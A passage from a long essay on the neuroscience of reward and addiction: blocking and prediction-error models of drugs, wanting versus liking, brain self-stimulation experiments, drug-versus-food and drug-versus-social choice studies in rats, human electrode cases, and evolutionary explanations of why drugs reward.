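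The third prediction is that blocking should fail when the reward is a drug. Blocking is Kamin's finding that a reliable first cue keeps an animal from learning about a second. If a drug always leaves some prediction error, the animal should keep learning about new cues.

Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found blocking in rats, which is hard to reconcile with an error that never disappears. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises Redish's model so that long-term use raises the brain's baseline for measuring reward, and the revised model predicts blocking with cocaine.

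Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine makes dopamine last longer, but dopamine cells tend to fire less because the accumulated dopamine inhibits them. Nicotine makes the cells fire in bursts, so it should imitate a prediction error more closely.

Researchers gave 134 male rats either nicotine through a catheter or food pellets. For ten days, half the rats in each group received the reward together with a first cue, a light or a tone. The others received the cue and the reward at different times. Over the next four days, all the rats received the reward together with a second cue, and the rats that had received the first cue with the reward also received that cue again. Finally, the rats could press either a lever that switched on the second cue or an inactive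 lever. The researchers measured the share of presses on the first lever, so 50% meant the cue had no value to the rats.

| Reward | First cue already predicted it | First cue did not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

With food, the familiar cue reduced learning about the new one, as in Kamin's experiments. With nicotine it did not, which Jaffe and colleagues took as support for Redish. But the nicotine rats had not clearly learned about the second cue even when no other cue interfered, since 55% was not reliably above chance, so there may have been no learning for the familiar cue to block. The difference between the food and nicotine results was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

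The stronger claim rests on seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. They made 91% of their presses on the lever for that cue and 74% on the lever for the second. For eight comparable rats given food, the figures were 92% and 66%. The drop was statistically significant for food but not for nicotine, though a real drop could easily miss significance with so few animals. The analysis also compared each rat's responses to the two cues. A more direct test would have compared these rats with high-responding rats that had no familiar cue to block the new one.

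Redish reads the experiment more favourably, saying that the high responders showed blocking with food but not with nicotine. But each rat received only one of the two rewards. Blocking is also a delicate effect even with food, and in mice it depends on the type of cue and length of training, so its absence is weak evidence on its own.

The observation that even an expected drug produces dopamine still stands, and some animals may learn from that dopamine in the way Redish described. Most rats in such experiments take less of a drug when it becomes harder to get, but a minority do not. Redish suggests that the majority may be keeping the amount of drug in their bodies near a preferred level, while the original model describes the minority. This is plausible, since most people who try a drug don't become addicted either, but researchers still need to test whether the same animals show both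 runaway drug-taking and a failure of blocking.

### Wanting and liking

A prediction error can strengthen behaviour without feeling good. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure of a reward, from wanting, the pull of the reward and its cues.

Berridge and Robinson could study wanting and liking separately because rats' facial expressions show whether they enjoy a taste. Rats lick their lips after something sweet and gape after something bitter. When Berridge and Robinson altered dopamine, the rats' pursuit of rewards changed but their expressions did not, whereas altering opioid signals did change the expressions. Lowenstein and Velazquez-Ulloa add that liking in mammals also involves the brain's own cannabinoids and depends on small "hot spots" scattered through several brain regions.

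Some people crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction holds that repeated use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so that a syringe or a familiar street corner triggers stronger craving, while pleasure stays the same or declines. Drugs also differ in how directly they affect wanting and liking. Heroin acts on the opioid receptors involved in liking and also raises dopamine, which is involved in wanting. Cocaine acts directly on dopamine and affects the opioid system only indirectly.

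Redish notes that the value V is closer to wanting than to liking because it guides choices. In his model, V builds up from one dose to the next, whereas Berridge and Robinson think the state of the body can immediately change how strongly a cue triggers wanting, without new learning.

Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, published an experiment in 2013 that supports this. Rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it. Their attraction to the lever must have come from their new need as well as from what they had learned.

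If addictive drugs act on this system, they may interfere with how the brain weighs its rewards against the body's needs, as well as raise the value of one more reward.

### The same cells as hunger and thirst

In *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need* (2024), Tan, Browne and colleagues looked for such interference in mice. After an injection of cocaine or morphine, hungry mice ate less and thirsty mice drank less. Mice given a drug daily for five days lost weight, and three days after the last dose they still ate and drank less than untreated mice.

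The researchers then used a microscope to watch individual cells in the accumbens while the mice ate, drank and received drugs. They followed the same cells throughout, which avoids some of the problems with comparing dopamine figures. Most of the cells with D1 receptors that responded to a drug also responded to food or water; only 5 of 111 responded to cocaine alone, and 5 of 85 to morphine alone. Cells that responded to cocaine, food and water responded most strongly to cocaine.

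Morphine's overlap with food and water was smaller among cells with D2 receptors, where it activated 75 cells that responded to food or water and 41 that did not. Cocaine activated few D2 cells. So although both drugs raise dopamine, they affect the cells downstream of it differently.

Over five days of repeated doses, some cells responded more and more strongly to the drug, which did not happen with repeated food or water. Separate groups of D1 cells normally become active as a meal begins, continues and ends, but this pattern broke down after the mice stopped receiving cocaine. Withdrawal from morphine left the D1 cells' responses unchanged and made the D2 cells more active.

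The drugs might have reduced appetite through some unrelated effect, such as nausea, so Tan and colleagues also silenced cells in the accumbens. The drugs then no longer suppressed eating and drinking, while silencing the same cells in mice given no drug made no difference. This is good evidence that the accumbens is part of the cause. The drugs also lost their effect on appetite in mice lacking the gene *Rheb* in the accumbens.

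The Transmitter's *Cocaine, morphine commandeer neurons normally activated by food, water in mice* quotes scientists on the limits of the work. Bruce Hope of the National Institute on Drug Abuse said it was unclear whether the drugs change the activity of *Rheb*. The mice also received injections, whereas people choose to take drugs, so animals that press a lever for a drug would match human drug use more closely.

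Research on rats that had given themselves cocaine also points to lasting changes. *Terminal Dopamine Release Kinetics in the Accumbens Core and Shell* reports that nerve endings' ability to release dopamine was less obviously affected in the shell than in the core. Yet in a related experiment on rats with a history of cocaine, neither rewards nor their cues raised dopamine in the shell, even though nerve endings there could still release it. In the core, rewards raised dopamine more than normal.

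A fig and a dose of morphine should both affect cells in the accumbens, because it lies downstream of the dopamine cells. This overlap doesn't by itself show that drugs bypass anything. Morphine differs from the fig because its signal reaches the accumbens without a detector having responded to anything the animal needs.

### Can expectation cancel a bypass?

Rats given cocaine showed blocking, as they do with food, although cocaine raises dopamine without using a detector. These results count against using an uncancellable error as a test for bypass. The test would be convenient, because an experimenter could look for blocking without tracing the drug's path through the brain.

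The program that overwrites its own reward number is a simpler example. It bypasses the causes of its reward completely, but its prediction can still cancel the error. If it sets the number to 1,000 each time, its prediction will climb towards 1,000, the error will shrink to zero, and it will learn nothing from a new cue.

Cancellation depends on whether the interference comes before or after the learner subtracts its prediction. The program changes λ before the subtraction, but a drug that adds dopamine afterwards may be harder to offset. With cocaine, the dopamine cells could partly compensate by firing less when the learner expects a dose, so that less dopamine accumulates. That wouldn't work as well for amphetamine, which makes the cells release dopamine even when they aren't firing.

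On this reasoning, amphetamine is more likely than cocaine to produce an error that cannot be cancelled, but the experiments by Panlilio and Jaffe tested only cocaine and nicotine. Amphetamine also may not add a constant amount to the error. *Amphetamine disrupts haemodynamic correlates of prediction errors in nucleus accumbens* reports that the drug disturbs the changes in blood supply that normally accompany prediction errors, suggesting that it distorts the signal.

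At most, then, some drugs produce a prediction error that learning cannot cancel, perhaps only in some animals. Cocaine, nicotine, amphetamine and opioids all count as bypassing because of where they enter the chain, whether or not the animal can learn to expect their effects.

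## What happens when current goes straight to the reward circuit, and does it grip harder than drugs or food?

Drugs reach the reward circuit through the blood, while an electrode delivers current straight to the tissue around its tip. In intracranial self-stimulation, an animal works to deliver this current to its own brain. Experiments that let animals choose between rewards only partly support the ranking in popular accounts, which often describe self-stimulation as more tempting than drugs, and drugs as more tempting than food.

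### A misplaced electrode

In 1953, the psychologist James Olds was at McGill University in Montreal, where a graduate student, Peter Milner, was teaching him to implant electrodes. They were aiming at a part of the midbrain involved in sleep and waking. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that Olds's first electrode landed well forward of its target. An X-ray revealed the mistake, but the rat died before they had finished testing it and they could not recover its brain, so nobody knows exactly which tissue the electrode stimulated.

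The memoir *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes Olds's account of the rat. Olds gave it a brief shock to the brain whenever it entered one corner of a large box, and it kept coming back to that corner. After several returns it wandered off and fell asleep, but the next day it seemed even more interested. Olds could lead it to another corner within five minutes by giving a shock for each step in the right direction.

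He then kept the rat without food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to stop there and never went on to the food. This result came from a single animal in a few sessions, and much of the later work was on how far it generalised.

### Current on, current off

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, tested 15 rats in a box with a large lever, which Milner built. The lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains. Olds and Milner divided the time into half-minutes and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results by electrode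 site:

| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

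Stimulating the septal area, a small region just above the hypothalamus, had the clearest effect. At several other sites the current made little difference, and the two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed only when the current was off, which suggests they disliked it. But most sites were tested in only one or two rats. The measure also doesn't capture how fast the rats pressed, since one press in half a minute counts the same as thirty.

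Larger surveys followed. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an early one with 76 electrodes scattered through the midbrain and forebrain. Rats worked for current at 36 of these points and avoided it at 11. Current at the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

Olds also counted how often rats pressed the pedal for current. Each press gave at most half a second of it, and the rat had to release the pedal to get more. Rats whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. Rats with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus commonly pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and a site in the midbrain produced 7,000 presses an hour. The rate was 400 to 1,100 at the front of the hypothalamus and about 200 in the foremost part of the forebrain.

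These rates don't measure amounts of reward. Olds thought they depended largely on how many reward-related cells the current could reach. At one septal site, the rate jumped to 500 an hour at a very low current and stayed there when he made the current 15 times stronger, presumably because no more such cells were nearby. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, Olds's 1965 review, adds that stimulating the hypothalamus made rats more active in general, while stimulating the brain's smell-related cortex often made them less active. A restless rat will press more often than a calm one, even for an equally good reward.

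### The rat that never stopped

A teaching document from ENS Lyon describes a rat that stimulates itself without pause and no longer takes the time to eat. Macmillan's textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* makes a more careful claim, that some of Olds's rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest and as often as 5,000 times an hour. It cites *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1956), the magazine article that made the discovery famous.

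Both figures are based on data, but they describe the extremes. The first rat Olds tested with a lever pressed it about 720 times an hour. In his 48-hour tests, one rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down much sooner. One of them pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

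The claim about eating comes from experiments that gave rats little time to eat. When Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats access to the current around the clock in 1964, with food and water always available, the rats kept eating, drinking and sleeping between bouts of pressing.

### What the current excites

An electrode can't select one kind of cell. Olds estimated that his current fired cells at least half a millimetre from the tip, a range that includes cells with quite different jobs in a rat's hypothalamus. The current also excites fibres passing through the area, so its effects may arise far from the electrode. The most reliable site is the medial forebrain bundle, a cable of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus and connects the forebrain with the midbrain. According to *Simultaneous dopamine and single unit recordings*, its fibres use several chemical messengers, including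 dopamine and GABA.

Dopamine fibres are very thin and hard to excite with brief pulses. Charles Gallistel, Peter Shizgal and John Yeomans argued in 1981 that an electrode's current mainly drives thicker, faster fibres, which then excite the dopamine cells. If so, a typical electrode enters the chain at the transmission step, as opioids and nicotine do, and the dopamine cells respond as they would to ordinary input.

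Some of this input overlaps with the signals that food produces. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when the experimenters switched on the current also pressed at a high rate to get it. *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) describes recordings from 764 cells in and near the hypothalamus of monkeys that responded to stimulation of a rewarding site. Only 13.6% of these cells also responded to the sight or taste of food.

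A rat's bodily needs can still affect how much it will work for current. Olds found that rats pressed more when hungry at some sites, while at others pressing depended on male hormones. One castrated rat worked for 15 microamperes when it had plenty of testosterone, but would not press even for 55 when it had little. Across 16 animals, sites where hunger raised the pressing rate tended to be ones where testosterone lowered it, and vice versa. So although the current needs no detector, the body's state may still affect how the circuit further along responds to the signal.

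### Dopamine during self-stimulation

In *Dissociation of dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens from intracranial self-stimulation*, Garris, Kilpatrick and colleagues (1999) tested whether each press releases a burst of dopamine. They put stimulating electrodes among rats' dopamine cells and measured dopamine in the accumbens with voltammetry, the fast method described earlier.

Rats learned to press for the current only if it triggered dopamine release when the experimenters delivered it. But once these rats were pressing for it themselves, the sensors rarely detected any dopamine. Garris and colleagues concluded that activating dopamine cells seems necessary for learning to self-stimulate, but that dopamine may signal novelty or the expectation of reward more than the reward itself.

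This fall in dopamine is odd only if the rat is working for dopamine itself. The mouse in the earlier example would keep coming back for sugar water because its prediction stayed high, even as the error shrank. A rat that chooses when each shock comes can likewise predict it well. Another possible explanation is that nerve endings release less dopamine after many stimulations in quick succession, whatever the animal expects. The fall is also not universal, since the later recordings in *Simultaneous dopamine and single unit recordings* found dopamine release while rats stimulated the medial forebrain bundle.

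### Why rats rarely tire of it but quickly give up

A hungry rat stops eating when its stomach stretches and nutrients reach its blood, but a rat that presses a lever only for brain stimulation gets neither signal. *Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway* reports an experiment that used light instead of current to excite a pathway from the hypothalamus to the midbrain. The light made rats eat, but their eating slowed after 4 to 5 grams of food, so the feedback from food still worked in these rats.

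This persistent habit can fade soon after the current ends. When Olds switched it off after half an hour, his first lever-pressing rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One shock that the rat hadn't pressed for was enough to start it again. Mice that stimulate themselves with light behave similarly. According to *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability*, their self-stimulation dropped rapidly after the experimenters disconnected the laser and recovered when they reconnected it.

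J. Anthony Deutsch proposed in the early 1960s that each shock both rewards the rat and leaves a brief urge for another. Without a new shock, the urge fades and the rat stops pressing. This explains the effect of the free shock, but it can't explain everything. In one of Olds's mazes, rats ran for current on four successive days. Their first run of the day averaged more than 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the next three. They hadn't had a shock since the day before, so they ran because of what they had learned.

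The timing of the reward may explain much of the rest. A rat that has received current within an instant of every press notices at once when the current stops. With the learning rate of 0.5 used in the earlier examples, seven missed rewards would reduce a prediction of 10 to less than 0.1. Food usually arrives less regularly and after a short delay, so its absence is harder to notice. In 1965, Gibson and colleagues compared current with sugar water that rats received just as directly, and the rats gave up on both about equally quickly. If timing is the explanation, the free shock would work partly as a signal that the lever delivers current again.

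### How much current does a rat choose?

If current were purely rewarding, a rat should take as much as it can. Larry Stein and Oakley Ray tested this in 1959 by giving rats two levers, as Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* describes. Both levers delivered the same brief train of pulses, but one also raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. Five-minute periods with stimulation alternated with five-minute periods without it.

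In records lasting six and four hours, two rats each kept the current within fairly narrow limits by switching levers from time to time. A rat trying to maximise the current would have stayed on the first lever.

Stein and Ray's rats may have settled on that level because more current would have added more discomfort than reward, not because they had had enough reward. Olds had found that in the middle of the hypothalamus, pressing rose with the current, dipped, and rose again. He attributed the dips to the current spreading into neighbouring areas where stimulation is unpleasant. Such discomfort would have limited the rats much as fear of the very largest dummy eggs held back Baerends's gulls.

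### Food or current

The most dramatic claim about self-stimulation is that rats will starve for it. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a 1970 Caltech article, Olds describes rats that had 45 minutes a day to press a pedal for food, just enough time to stay healthy. When the experimenters added a pedal for brain stimulation, the rats almost gave up food and would have died without intervention.

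Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) ran the experiment behind this story in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, and their result was narrower than Olds's version. They compared rats with septal and hypothalamic electrodes, and only those with hypothalamic electrodes starved themselves. The short session also matters, because a rat that spends half an hour on the stimulation pedal loses most of its day's food, whereas Valenstein and Beer's rats could eat whenever they paused.

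Rats will also endure pain for the current. Olds let them stimulate themselves three times at one lever, then made them cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats crossed at shock levels that stopped hungry rats from running for food. In 1958 he described the drive for current as at least twice as strong as a day's hunger in some cases, and by 1970 he wrote that rats took four times as much shock for it.

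The monkeys in Bursten and Delgado's *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (1958), by contrast, valued food more than the stimulation, although the stimulation did reinforce their behaviour.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure used. A single choice shows which reward an animal prefers at a given level of effort, but not how hard it will work to keep that reward when the required effort rises. In 1981, Steven Hursh and Benjamin Natelson tested this by letting rats work for both food and current and raising the number of presses each required. When both took few presses, the rats pressed more for current. As the requirement rose, they cut back sharply on current but kept up their food intake, and their preference reversed.

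Animals need food and nothing can replace it, so it makes sense that demand for food falls less than demand for current as each becomes harder to get. The rats preferred current under some conditions, chiefly when it was easy to get, immediate and delivered to the hypothalamus, but these results don't justify ranking it above food in general.

### Cocaine or sweet water

The evidence that drugs grip harder than food is no stronger. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats a choice between a lever that delivered an intravenous dose of cocaine and one that gave them 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice, then made eight choices between them, ten minutes apart.

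Of the rats tested, 94% preferred saccharin to cocaine. The main group of 43 had never taken cocaine, and only one came to prefer it. The rats did find cocaine rewarding, since they chose it over plain water and a lever that did nothing. Equally sweet sugar water had the same effect as saccharin, so the preference was not due to saccharin's lack of calories.

Lenoir and colleagues then tried to tip the balance towards cocaine:

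| Change | Rats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to six times the cocaine dose | 11 | Saccharin still preferred |
| Saccharin delayed by up to 18 seconds | 11 | Slightly weaker preference for saccharin |
| Price of both raised from two presses to eight | 10 | Stronger preference for saccharin |
| Earlier training in which only cocaine was available | 24 | All but two switched away from cocaine |
| Three weeks of cocaine for six hours a day | 11 | None preferred cocaine |

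The last group is the most informative because its rats showed what researchers regard as a sign of addiction. They had raised their daily intake from about 7 mg to 26 mg, yet they still switched to saccharin within ten days.

The rats chose saccharin over cocaine, even though cocaine bypasses the detectors and saccharin only exploits one. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce, and that intense sweetness therefore produces an abnormally large reward signal. That would make saccharin a supernormal stimulus that rats prefer to a drug. However, the experiment measured choices, not reward signals. The effect of a dose of cocaine also lasts for minutes, while the taste of saccharin lasts for seconds, so ten minutes after a dose, a rat may have less reason to want more cocaine than to want saccharin.

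### Drugs or company

In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues used the company of another rat, instead of sweet water, as the alternative to a drug. They trained rats to press one lever for the drug and another for time with a partner, then let them choose. The rats chose company over heroin or methamphetamine whatever the dose, the length of abstinence or their score on tests of addiction. Delaying the company or punishing the rats for choosing it weakened this preference.

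*What does a dollar mean to you?* summarises a later study by Venniro's group that extended the result to cocaine. Every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless the company came after a long delay or brought punishment.

How the rats stopped taking the drug also mattered. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports a test in which rats could press a lever that had once delivered methamphetamine. Rats that had stopped because researchers took the drug away pressed it more after 15 and 45 days than after one day. Rats that had given up the drug for company showed no such increase.

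These results don't hold for every drug or every rat. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports the opposite preference in a common laboratory strain. But *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* concludes from a growing number of studies that the vast majority of animals forgo drugs when they have an alternative. Earlier experiments gave rats in bare cages a choice between a drug and nothing, which made drugs look harder to resist than they are.

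Social contact may also act on the same circuit as the drugs. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) identified midbrain cells that became active when rats met younger rats, and found that rats would work to have these cells switched on artificially. The natural reward and its artificial replacement can therefore share cells, and rats can still choose the natural one over a drug.

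### Light, shock and persistence

Preferring a reward is different from being unable to give it up, which researchers often test by adding punishment. In 2004, Louk Vanderschuren and Barry Everitt trained rats to seek either cocaine or sugar, then played a tone that the rats had learned to associate with a foot shock. The tone suppressed the search for sugar, and for cocaine in rats with limited experience of the drug. After prolonged use, it no longer suppressed the search for cocaine, so for these rats the drug was harder to give up than sugar.

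Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested whether stimulating dopamine cells alone could produce such persistence. They made these cells sensitive to light in mice, so that when a mouse pressed a lever, a laser excited only those cells. This avoids the electrode's main weakness, which is that it also excites neighbouring cells, and removes the drug's other effects on the body.

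All the mice readily learned to press. After weeks without the laser, cues associated with it made them start pressing again. When the researchers added a mild foot shock, some mice stopped and others carried on. The persistent mice had more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps weigh outcomes, and reducing that activity made them less compulsive.

Pascoli et al. (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, traced the difference to the connection from this region to the upper part of the striatum. The connection stayed stronger in the roughly 60% of mice that persevered. Strengthening it in mice that had stopped made them press despite the shocks, and weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the connection changed the behaviour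 in both directions.

The mice were genetically identical, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), so inherited differences cannot explain why only some persisted. The researchers suspect that different life experiences altered how the animals' genes and brains functioned.

For comparison, Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues reported in 2004 that after about three months of cocaine, 17% of rats met all three of their criteria for addiction, including persistence under shock. The species, criteria and training differ, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing, but they are consistent with direct stimulation making more animals compulsive than cocaine does. Later work from the laboratory that ran the light experiments suggests a reason for such a difference. Cocaine also raises serotonin, which seems to protect many animals from becoming compulsive.

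The evidence that direct stimulation has a stronger hold is therefore better for persistence under punishment than for preference. No experiment has compared food, a drug and direct stimulation in the same animals using the same tests of choice, effort and punishment, as a real ranking would require.

### People with electrodes

Reports of electrodes in people began in the 1950s. In a 1965 review, Olds mentions patients who described "extreme euphoria" and others who felt less pain or a sense of well-being, but he notes that such reports were few and brief. Doctors had implanted the electrodes as treatment, so the patients were also seriously ill.

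Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, produced the best-known cases. In 1963 he described a man with epilepsy who carried a box with buttons that stimulated several sites in his brain. The man found septal stimulation pleasant and likened it to building up to an orgasm. Yet the button he pressed most often gave him the frustrating feeling that he was about to recall a memory, which suggests that frequent pressing is a poor measure of pleasure in people, as it is in rats.

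In 1972, Heath reported on a young man he called B-19, who stimulated his own brain up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath was trying to change the man's homosexuality, and he and his colleague Charles Moan arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute while they recorded his brain activity. Many of Heath's other patients had schizophrenia, so it is doubtful that they could consent freely, and the early operations caused serious complications. Alan Baumeister reviewed the programme in 2000 and judged it harshly even by the standards of its time.

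The evidence is also weak. Heath had few patients and few controls for suggestion, and he relied on what very ill people told a doctor who expected them to feel pleasure. B-19's 500 presses an hour show that the current reinforced pressing, but they don't establish that the current felt better than anything else in his life.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a more disturbing case in 1986. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station for sensation, and could control the current herself. At some settings, the current produced erotic sensations. Her use grew over about two years. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

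This case shows that direct stimulation can take over a person's life. But the woman was in severe pain, which the device was meant to relieve, and we can't infer from a single case how often the same thing would happen to other people.

Deep brain stimulation, now widely used for Parkinson's disease, has put electrodes into far more patients. It can cause elated or impulsive behaviour, especially if the current spreads beyond its target, but compulsive self-stimulation is rare. One likely reason is that the current usually runs continuously at a strength the doctor sets, so it doesn't follow, and therefore reinforce, any particular action.

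Stimulating areas near the reward circuit doesn't reliably make people feel good, either. Darin Dougherty and colleagues (2015) implanted electrodes near the accumbens in 30 people with severe depression. After 16 weeks, 20% of those receiving current had improved substantially, compared with 14% of those whose devices were off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins (2012) describe a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens. He became happier as his doctor raised the voltage, and at the highest settings the feeling overwhelmed him. The next day he asked for a little more current than the treatment required but, like Stein and Ray's rats, not for the maximum. He wanted to feel slightly happier for a few weeks, and the doctor refused.

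## Why did natural selection leave reward circuits open to drugs and electrodes?

The ancestors of Olds's rats, and of the man who asked his doctor for more current, never had electrodes in their brains, so natural selection had no chance to protect reward circuits against them. The usual explanation for drugs is similar. In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997), Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argue that pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, are evolutionarily new. These drugs act directly on ancient brain mechanisms and produce a false signal of a fitness benefit.

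Hagen and colleagues use the name "hijack hypothesis" for the view that people have selected drugs for their effect on dopamine, but the dopamine system has not evolved in response to drugs. They call it this because so many reviews describe drugs as hijacking the brain. They quote a clear version from the neuroscientist Roy Wise, who traces addiction largely to controlled fire, hypodermic syringes, and the cork and bottle. On this view, drug use is an evolutionary mismatch, in which a change of environment stops a trait from producing the effect that selection favoured it for.

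This explanation is hard to dispute for electrodes, but for drugs it depends on the claim that our ancestors rarely encountered them, which researchers can check.

### Poisons that people enjoy

Nicotine, cocaine, caffeine and morphine are poisons that plants evolved as a defense against plant-eating animals. In *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008) ask why chemicals that evolved to punish animals reward people.

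The evidence that these chemicals are defences is clearest for nicotine. Wild tobacco plants genetically altered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf area to animals as ordinary plants. In another experiment, researchers gave plants a hormone that raises nicotine and other defences, and mammals then ate less of the plants. But when no animals attacked, the treated plants produced 26% less seed than untreated ones. Selection would hardly have kept a chemical with this drawback if it had also made animals return to eat more.

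Animals have lived alongside plants on land for about 400 million years and have evolved many defences against plant toxins, including bitter taste. Humans have about 25 working genes for bitter taste receptors but only three for sweet and savoury ones, and can detect some bitter compounds at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to detect sugar. All the common plant drugs taste bitter. Nicotine also makes beginners ill, and 0.6 mg, about what a light cigarette delivers, can cause nausea, sweating and dizziness. Nicotine therefore triggers the body's defences against poison even while it raises dopamine.

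### What the liver enzymes show

Sullivan and colleagues' main evidence against the hijack hypothesis comes from the cytochrome P450 enzymes, a large family that includes most of those the liver uses to break down toxins. If our ancestors had stopped encountering plant toxins, mutations that disabled these enzymes would have done little harm and would have accumulated.

Geneticists looked for signs of this by sequencing 11 of the genes in 93 people of varied ancestry. They compared mutations that change the protein with those that don't. Without selection, the ratio of the two, adjusted for how many of each are possible, should be close to 1. It was 0.27 across all the genes and only 0.08 for CYP2A6, the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine, so selection had removed most changes to that enzyme.

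Genetic differences between populations may also reflect local plants. People in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey often have extra working copies of the gene for CYP2D6, which breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like compounds. The opium poppy is native to the region around Turkey, and many people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, which contains amphetamine-like compounds. By contrast, about 4% of Japanese people have no working CYP2A6, which Sullivan and colleagues take as a sign that selection by some toxins was weaker in some places.

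This is good evidence that our ancestors regularly ate plant toxins, but weaker evidence that they regularly took drugs. The enzymes process many other compounds, and tobacco is native mainly to the Americas, so it cannot explain why selection preserved CYP2A6 in Africa or Asia. The oldest known trace of tobacco use is a few charred seeds, about 12,300 years old, from a hearth in Utah, which Daron Duke and colleagues reported in 2021.

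Liver enzymes are also a poor defence against reinforcement. Nicotine from a cigarette reaches the brain within about 20 seconds, before the liver has removed much of it. The enzymes can shorten the drug's effect, but they can't prevent the early rise in dopamine that strengthens the habit of smoking.

Sullivan and colleagues reply that fast delivery is not new either. People can chew or smoke many plants with little equipment, and some traditional methods chemically free the drug so that it passes through the lining of the mouth. They think it plausible that people have done this for more than 100,000 years, but no direct evidence supports a date that early.

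They also accept that heroin might be a genuine mismatch, but argue it is a poor model for drug use in general. In a 2004 survey of Americans, 0.2% had used heroin in the past year and 34% had used tobacco. That is a fair point about why people use drugs, but it matters less for why the reward circuit is open to them, since even a rarely used drug shows what the circuit will respond to.

### Does the brain regulate its intake of poisons?

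Hagen and colleagues propose an alternative, the neurotoxin regulation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the brain evolved to control how much plant toxin a person consumes, keeping the dose high enough to be useful and low enough to be safe.

This explanation only works if the toxins had some benefit, and the main candidate is protection against parasitic worms. The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, is a precedent. Nicotine makes healthy hornworms use their food less efficiently, but it is even worse for a wasp whose larvae grow inside them, and infected hornworms do better with nicotine than without it. Nicotine and arecoline, the drug in betel nut, also kill worms in livestock, and some farmers still use them for this.

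In 2014, Casey Roulette and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 206 men of the Aka, a foraging people in Central Africa who smoke heavily and have little access to deworming medicine. Men with more cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, tended to have fewer worm eggs in their stools. The hypothesis predicts this, but the pattern could also arise if healthier men can get more tobacco. Even if nicotine did kill the worms, that wouldn't show that people evolved to seek it out for that reason.

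Hagen and colleagues also point out that the body often breaks drugs down more slowly during an infection, which would keep a useful toxin in the blood longer. But they note that the evidence is more complicated for CYP2A6, the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine. The slowdown could equally be a side effect of inflammation.

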